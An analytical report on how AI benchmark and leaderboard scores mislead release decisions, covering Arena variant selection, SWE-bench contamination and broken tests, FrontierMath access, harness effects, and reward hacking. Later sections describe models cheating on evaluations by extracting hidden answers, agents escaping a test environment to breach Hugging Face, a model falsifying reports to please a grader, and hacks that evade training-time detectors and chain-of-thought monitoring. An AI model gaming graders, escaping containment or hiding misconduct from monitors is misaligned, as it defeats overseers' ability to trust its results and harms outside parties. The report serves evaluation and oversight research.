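Singh and colleagues approximate the expected gain from choosing the best of *N* equally good variants as √(2 ln *N*) standard errors, which is too high when *N* is small. For 27 variants it gives 2.6 instead of 2.0. LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 expected without the approximation.

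Small errors can change a ranking. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly points out that the difference is ordinary noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. But a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

### Real gains in what voters like

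Singh and colleagues also claimed a much larger effect from a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* is a technical critique of an earlier version that put the gain at 100 points. It objects that the result depends entirely on the researchers' assumption about how much the variants differ.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Suppose the 27 variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, sampling error raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, so the winner scores about 42 points above the average variant. Only about 4 of those points are luck. The other 38 are a real advantage with the voters, which would remain if new votes were collected.

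Singh and colleagues count the whole gain from choosing the best-scoring version as bias, which is misleading if the developer releases that version. LMArena says that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". This is true only if voters prefer better answers. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. But test users had also liked the GPT-4o update. A voter who can't check a long answer may choose it because it looks thorough, even if it is no more accurate.

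Most of Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd must reflect a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions. Luck alone can't explain a fall that large. In the test with identical copies, 17 points covered four places, so an overstatement of 13 points might account for about three places. The experimental version would probably have done well in a second round of voting too, so a retest wouldn't have exposed the problem.

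### The Arena's rules since 2025

The operators, who now call the site Arena, have tightened their rules. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025, models tested anonymously before release have carried a "preliminary" tag until they collect enough fresh votes. LMArena had originally promised such a tag only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and had required 2,000 fresh votes to remove it. Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer specifies how many votes are needed.

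The policy also doesn't make clear whether votes from the selection round still count. If a score rests on 3,000 of those votes and 2,000 fresh ones, an overstatement of 13 points shrinks to about 8. If the operators drop the old votes, the overstatement disappears at once. Arena dropped older votes in July 2026, when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason in the changelog.

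Arena has also addressed the Llama 4 mismatch directly. A developer that wants a model listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will ship, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This rule was already in the 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). That version also said developers could choose a system prompt for public models, but the October text does not include that sentence.

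Singh and colleagues had also asked for a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Arena has adopted neither. Developers can still test as many variants as the system has capacity for, receive the results privately, and withdraw a model before its test is finished. Readers therefore still can't tell whether a high score came from the only variant a developer tested or the best of 27.

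Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an investment research note, warns that because the companies Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations, even the appearance of influence could damage trust in the ranking. This isn't evidence that anyone has bought a better score, but publishing the private results would make that suspicion easier to dispel.

Arena now measures more than preferences. Since June 2026 it has ranked agents partly on how they behave in real tasks, and in October it added an Alignment Index that covers unauthorised actions and false claims of finishing a job. Such measures can also be flawed, as Arena's "steerability" score was until September. It counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score.

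### Choosing a candidate inside a company

A company that picks its release candidate by score faces the same problems with its own tests. It should record every candidate it tried, as it should with a pass-or-fail test, including those a team abandoned halfway because of poor early scores.

The company should then retest the winner on fresh data and report only the new score, even if it is lower. If 27 candidates each receive 3,000 votes, another 3,000 for the winner add less than 4% to the total. If the company instead retests the top five and publishes the highest new score, luck will again inflate the result, though by less than before.

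Because fresh data won't correct for a preference for long or charming answers, the company also needs a measure it didn't use to select the candidate. For example, it could choose the candidate by users' votes, then have experts check a sample of answers for errors without knowing which model wrote them. If the candidate wins more votes but makes more mistakes, the company shouldn't release it based on the votes.

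Finally, the company has to release the same version that passed the test. Engineers can compute a checksum of the model's weights (a short code that changes if the file changes) before the test and compare it at release. They also need to record the system prompt and settings, since a new prompt can change a model's tone even when the weights stay the same. If anything has changed, the old score belongs to a different product, and the company should repeat the test or leave the score out of its announcement.

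## SWE-bench, a public coding test that models had seen

A coding test scores a program by whether it passes a set of checks, so the result doesn't depend on voters' taste. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a test of this kind, made from 2,294 real repairs and improvements to 12 popular Python projects. OpenAI later used it as evidence in its safety ratings, although anyone, including companies that collect training data, could read the tasks and answers online.

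### A task and its hidden tests

Each task comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store projects in repositories (a project's code and its history). Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. The model receives an issue and the repository as it stood before a human programmer resolved the issue, and has to edit the code to resolve it. A scoring program then runs unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour, which the model isn't shown. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and must now pass, while the others already passed and must still pass, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

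In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Some of the difficulty was unfair, because the tests often checked details missing from the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers judging each task. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of those reviewed. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a new set, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review had removed many impossible tasks.

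### Evidence for a safety rating

OpenAI's Preparedness team made the subset because it wanted to use the benchmark itself. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, coding ability was a key part of the Medium level for "model autonomy", and Medium was the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model. In the system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the result on SWE-bench Verified "elevates it to Medium". No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level for autonomy.

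The rating depended on how OpenAI ran the test. With Agentless, a freely available program that guides a model through each task, the o3-mini launch candidate scored 39%, less than the older o1's 48%. With OpenAI's internal tools, a slightly different o3-mini checkpoint scored 61%. OpenAI doesn't say which result decided the rating, but it was almost certainly the 61%, since o1 had scored 48% without being rated Medium. A tester without those tools would have seen no reason to raise the rating.

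The second version of the framework replaced the autonomy category with AI self-improvement, and OpenAI kept the benchmark. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports a score of 71% for a version of o3 that hadn't been trained to refuse requests. OpenAI took this as evidence of competence on well-specified coding tasks, but rated the models below High because they did poorly on more open-ended work. In August 2025, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* still listed the benchmark among its self-improvement evaluations.

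SWE-bench did not stop a release in any of these cases, and OpenAI sensibly combined it with other tests, some of them private. OpenAI also knew about the benchmark's main weakness, having warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text were likely to have already seen these tasks.

### The audit of February 2026

Scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly. The first three figures below come from leaderboard entries in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), and the last two from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

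| Date | System | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 22.4% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 49.0% |
| June 2025 | Warp, a coding agent | 71.0% |
| About August 2025 | Best result | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best result | 80.9% |

OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each task. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for at least 59.4% of these tasks.

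That figure applies only to the tasks o3 struggled with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. But if a model can't pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%, and the best model was already at 80.9%.

The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited tasks. In one task, the model had to make a program read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name wasn't in the issue, so a correct solution that used another name failed. The tests were too wide in another 18.8% of the tasks. One of these tasks described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

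The 2024 reviewers had missed these faults despite discarding more than two thirds of the tasks. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which tasks a strong model kept failing.

OpenAI also found that a model could pass some of the faulty tasks by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have added this parameter, and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it.

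Faulty tests and contamination can therefore distort a score in opposite directions. Suppose two models can each solve 90% of the 418 sound tasks. One was not trained on the benchmark and fails all 82 faulty tasks, so it solves 376 tasks in total and scores 75.2%. The other has memorized enough to pass 31 of the faulty tasks as well, so it scores 81.4%. Both scores are below the models' true ability of 90%, and the 6-point gap between them comes entirely from memorization.

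Which error is more dangerous depends on how the score is used. If a company uses it to advertise a coding product, contamination is worse because it makes the product look better than it is. In a test for dangerous self-improvement, faulty tests are worse because they can make a capable model look harmless, while contamination overstates the danger. Contamination still does harm in that case, because a team that wants to launch can dismiss a high score as memorization.

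### How to tell whether a model has seen the answers

Companies rarely publish their training data, so testers have to infer what a model has seen. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers, when given only a task's ID. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, a separate automated judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. Such exact recall is strong evidence that a model had seen the tasks, but OpenAI published only examples, not the number of tasks each model could recall.

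Weaker forms of recall, such as naming the relevant files, are harder to interpret because an informed guess can look like memory. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports earlier research in which models could name those files in up to 76% of cases on SWE-bench and up to 53% of cases outside it.

Another method is to disguise the task, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote some passages, while checking that the program still behaved the same and had the same bug. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming caused most of the drop. On one task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

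The disguise might have made the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% with and without the disguise. This is a good control but a small one, because the model solved only about 19 tasks, and a proportionate drop would have been only four or five tasks. The experiment also doesn't distinguish remembering an answer from knowing a project well. A programmer who has used the web framework Django for years would also work more slowly if someone renamed all its parts. That knowledge is useful, but it won't help a customer whose code is private.

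*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for evidence of contamination in the repository. It gives a model the start of unusual code snippets and counts how often the model completes them exactly. If the model does so more often than chance would explain, it has probably trained on that repository. The method then checks whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, it distinguished contaminated tasks from clean ones well, with fewer than 10% false alarms.

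When Wu and colleagues removed contaminated tasks, the success rates of the top ten systems on tasks lasting one to four hours fell by more than a fifth. SWE-bench Verified has only 45 tasks longer than an hour, though, so a few tasks can change that result a lot. The researchers also found that the effect of contamination had shrunk from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and concluded that newer models generalise better.

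OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it. Both conclusions could be right. A strong model can solve most sound tasks without remembering them, so memory adds little to its total score. But the last few points come largely from faulty tasks, where memory may be the only way to pass, and those points determine which model is ahead.

Testers can also compare dates. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on older and newer issues, and took this as a sign that models weren't cheating. But Claude 2 solved under 5% of the tasks even when it was given the files it needed to edit, so few of its results could have come from memory anyway. *SWE-rebench* (2025) keeps collecting new issues, runs every model in the same way, and marks a result as possibly contaminated if the issues are older than the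 model.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench results for memorised tasks and left those tasks out of the headline scores. Excluding them is better than ignoring the problem, but it makes scores harder to compare. OpenAI had already been using 477 of the 500 tasks, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", uses 484.

### Five months with SWE-bench Pro

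When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced as harder and more resistant to contamination. OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI hadn't yet audited Pro's tests as it had Verified's.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken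 and withdrew its recommendation.

As in Verified, some tests were too strict, which can lower a model's score. Some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which can raise the score. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

The top score of 80.3% is suspicious. The engineers counted 65.9% of the tasks as sound. A model that solved all of these and passed every task with weak tests would score only 75.3%. The remaining 5 points, or about 37 tasks, would have to come from tasks with overly strict tests or bad descriptions. Some models may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the answer, and others copied it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the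 benchmark because some models took fixes from the projects' stored histories.

OpenAI could have found out earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes a post from the day after the February recommendation and an account by someone who independently audited the whole set. The auditor found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and reported this to the maintainers, but got no reply. The audit was possible only because the tasks were public.

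OpenAI traces the faults to how both benchmarks were created. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and don't try to allow for every other correct solution. A constantly refreshed benchmark built from the same kind of material may have the same faults. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, and prefers to keep them private.

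### FrontierMath and the problem of access

FrontierMath shows how a private test can go wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute, had mathematicians write hundreds of difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, and kept almost all of them secret. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score for o3. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch was still finalising that set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

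Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. But a company can benefit from seeing test problems without training on them, by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on them or by writing similar problems for training. OpenAI's competitors had no such access, and outsiders who read the o3 announcement couldn't adjust for the difference.

The held-out set lets Epoch compare a model's results on the two parts, but 50 problems are enough to detect only a large gap. Suppose a model solves 60% of the 250 problems OpenAI has seen in full and 50% of the 50 held-out problems. The standard error of that 10-point difference is about 7.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The held-out problems could also be harder.

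Secrecy also did not ensure that the answers were correct. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a corrected version after errors turned up in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4, the hardest level, shrank from 50 problems to 43. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score had been about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025.

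If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. But a wrong key can also help detect contamination. There are many ways to make a mistake in a hard problem, so a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key has probably seen it. Epoch could easily run this test by comparing new models' answers with its old ones.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

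ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, includes some puzzles that are semi-private. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish these, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's model. Keeping them unpublished therefore protects against accidental contamination, but preventing deliberate misuse by the company depends partly on trust.

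*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the model from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. It scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

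*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) correctly attributes the 37-point gap to the change of harness but understates the model's part. The model still had to solve the puzzles, and a harness that works well with one model may not do much for another.

A standard harness is better for ranking models, because every model is tested with the same software. For a capability threshold, the higher score matters more, since users can build better harnesses too. OpenAI noted this in 2024, when GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around it. If a developer had set a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, its choice of harness would have determined whether Astra crossed it. A release criterion therefore has to specify the harness or require the best one testers can find.

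### What secrecy can and can't do

Keeping a test private mainly protects against contamination, whether accidental or caused by a team deliberately training a model on the questions. For a public test, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings. Canary strings are unique pieces of text that let developers find the test in their training data and remove it, but only if they search for the strings.

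But keeping a test secret doesn't protect it from people with legitimate access, such as a sponsor or the company whose servers receive the questions. Secrecy also doesn't fix wrong answers, weak tests or an unsuitable harness, and it makes these problems harder for outsiders to notice. Independent researchers could read the SWE-bench tasks, so they were able to show that some were faulty. With FrontierMath, readers had to wait for Epoch to publish a correction.

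A developer that uses a private test in a release decision should therefore let an independent reviewer see the questions, the answers and some of the model's failed attempts. The reviewer should also check a sample of passes, because an audit of failures alone will miss tests that are too easy to satisfy. When the developer retires a set of questions, it can publish them so that outsiders can check whether it was right to rely on the old scores. It can then test the next model on unpublished questions.

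## GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of models that cheat on evaluations

A model can earn a false score even on a test it has never seen, by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on a set of programming tasks that METR could not say how capable the model was. METR's estimates of the length of task the model could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

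### How training rewards cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly, but the scorer can reward only what it checks. If it checks a program by running ten tests, a model can get full marks by writing a program that merely contains the ten expected answers, a practice researchers call reward hacking.

Very hard tasks may teach models to cheat most effectively. Suppose a model tries a task 1,000 times, never solves it, and tricks the scorer twice. Only those two attempts earn a reward, so training makes the model more likely to use the trick again.

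Models that cheat on evaluations generally know they are cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, even though they disavowed cheating when asked and showed that they knew users didn't want it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking emerges in the leading models without overfitting to a benchmark, so keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent it. The paper sorts past incidents into eight recurring flaws in test design and introduces BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for such flaws. NIST, the American standards agency, also tells evaluators to look for loopholes in their own tasks, because models may have learned hacking strategies in training.

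Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tried many kinds of training on small open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless they were told to look for hacks. This is probably because a model must stumble on an exploit before training can reinforce it, and small models rarely do. If so, the problem should get worse as models improve.

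### Three results for one model

METR usually measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To calculate it for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Task length means how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

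METR (2026) counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

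METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it also published the results of two other rules.

| How METR counts a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a limit of 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given | No |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If the tester discards the four cheating runs, the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The model's horizon is therefore below, at or above 40 hours, depending on which rule the tester uses.

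Suppose a developer's policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon of 40 hours or more. Sol would fall well short of that threshold under METR's standard rule and could ship with ordinary protections, but it would need the stronger safeguards under either of the other rules. If a company selling a coding agent instead required a horizon of at least 40 hours for release, Sol would fail under the standard rule and pass under the other two.

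Counting cheating as failure is right for the coding agent, because a faked program is useless to the customer. It is too lenient for a safety threshold, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. So 11.3 hours is closer to a lower limit on Sol's ability than to a best estimate. Counting every cheat as a success, much as OpenAI counted Astra's refusals in biology as correct answers, gives an upper limit. But that limit, 270 hours, is so far beyond the length of METR's tasks that it is hardly usable. Discarding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also assumes that Sol cheated as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't.

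A better remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the new instructions should state plainly what is forbidden. The criterion should also fix the scoring rule and the threshold in advance.

METR considered none of its three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, and so not at OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgment was reasonable, though a model that cheats on METR's tasks may have cheated on those benchmarks too. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

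### The attack on Hugging Face

Cheating can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated in August and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

If METR is right, protecting the answer key better might not have removed the reason for the attack. The incident also shows a gap in release criteria. They control what happens after testing, but in this case the testing itself caused the damage.

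OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on isolated environments alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

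That is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and knew what to look for. A second case, in September, is better evidence because it was new. A model in training reached the live internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Models that serve the grader

A model that cheats may have learned only a few tricks, or it may have learned a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to measure the general tendency, which they call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.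 The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and answered 4.

Such reasoning is only partial evidence, since a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers doesn't solve this, because the model may not believe the prompt. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that treat a false claim as fact.

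They made two copies of each model. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to process a list in the programming language Python), while the developer preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the developer prefers them).

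If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of cases and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap. The design works only if the two preferences are opposed. If the documents contained only one preference, a model might write comprehensions because it assumed the user liked them too, or just because it had recently read a lot about them.

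The team applied this to several checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later checkpoints. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

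They also tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion than the early checkpoint's did. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

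To check that the gap measures what they claim, the researchers tested the method on models whose behaviour they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap was much smaller for a reward-hacking model based on Kimi K2.5, as expected, since Redwood had assessed it as a weaker hacker. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to flatter.

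The o3 result comes from a single training run of an older model, before safety training that might have changed the result. The 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b are more worrying because OpenAI had released that model. However, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably try to please the grader for its own sake, not as part of a longer plan. That would make them less dangerous than a model that behaves well now to gain influence later.

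Either kind undermines a behaviour criterion. An honesty test on the late checkpoint shows a developer what the model does when it thinks honesty will be rewarded. The score may not carry over to users' tasks where the model thinks only the finished result counts. In a revision of its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for a model that acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI measures this only where the model's written reasoning mentions it, so the figure leaves out any gaming that the model doesn't write about.

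### Gray Swan's comparison

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for 20 models. The rate in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, a model asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

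The first, second, fourth and fifth rows below come from the tracker itself, and the others from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
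| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A difference as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8% can't be luck, but the small differences may well be. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, so the entire gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could come from a single scenario. Testers ran each variant five times, but those repeats aren't independent.

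The models rank differently on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39%, so any OpenAI model on the list cheated at least 39% of the time. CheatBench appeared before GPT-6.2 Astra, which may explain part of the difference. But Opus 5.5 is in both comparisons, and it would meet a release criterion of "less than 5% cheating" on Gray Swan's test and fail it on CheatBench.

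Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has full editorial control over them. It also runs private evaluations for AI labs, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. It keeps the test items private, so outsiders can't check the scenarios for faults.

A low rate is also ambiguous. In its report on Sol, METR found the model's overt cheating reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that OpenAI has largely fixed the problem, that the model hides it better, or that the model recognises the scenarios as tests. Gray Swan's figures can't show which explanation is correct.

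### Why a training signal can't also be the release test

Developers can respond to cheating by detecting it during training and penalising it, which works on the cheating that the detector catches. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that models may then learn to hack in ways the detector misses, so a detector that is useful early in training can be ineffective by the end.

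Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs and a monitor catches 16 of them. The developer penalises the kinds of cheating found in those 16 runs until they disappear, while the kinds the monitor missed keep earning rewards and spread from four runs to 12 in every 100. The monitor now detects no cheating, even though the true rate is 12%, because training against it removed only the cheating it could detect.

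A measure used in training therefore can't serve as independent evidence for a release. OpenAI may have broken this rule with GPT-5's sycophancy scores. The rule also applies when a team repeatedly tests a candidate and adjusts it until it passes, because this is a slower form of training on the release test, even though no program feeds the score back to the model.

A developer that keeps its best detector out of training gives up a chance to improve the model with it. The usual compromise is to train against one detector and reserve another for the release decision, but two detectors built on the same language model may well miss the same things. People outside the training team should build the second detector, and it should use some evidence of a different kind, such as a record of what changed on the computer.

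Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method for training models with a detector that misses some hacks. It sends what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could also prevent hacks that the detector had missed. They tested only small models and simple monitors, so the method isn't yet a substitute for a separate release test.

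### Keeping the chain of thought from graders

OpenAI applies the same rule to the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Reading it is one of the best ways to catch cheating, because models often write there what they are about to do. If a grader punished every mention of cheating, the model could score better by cheating without mentioning it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that under these guidelines, graders should penalise models for exploiting a test environment, but automated graders should not see the chain of thought. METR had already named OpenAI's restraint in exposing the chain of thought to graders as one of the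 practices that made Sol's misbehaviour visible.

OpenAI hasn't always managed to follow the rule. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's admission that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. The mistake still matters for release decisions, because a developer that intends to keep a measure independent has to check its training systems to know whether it succeeded.

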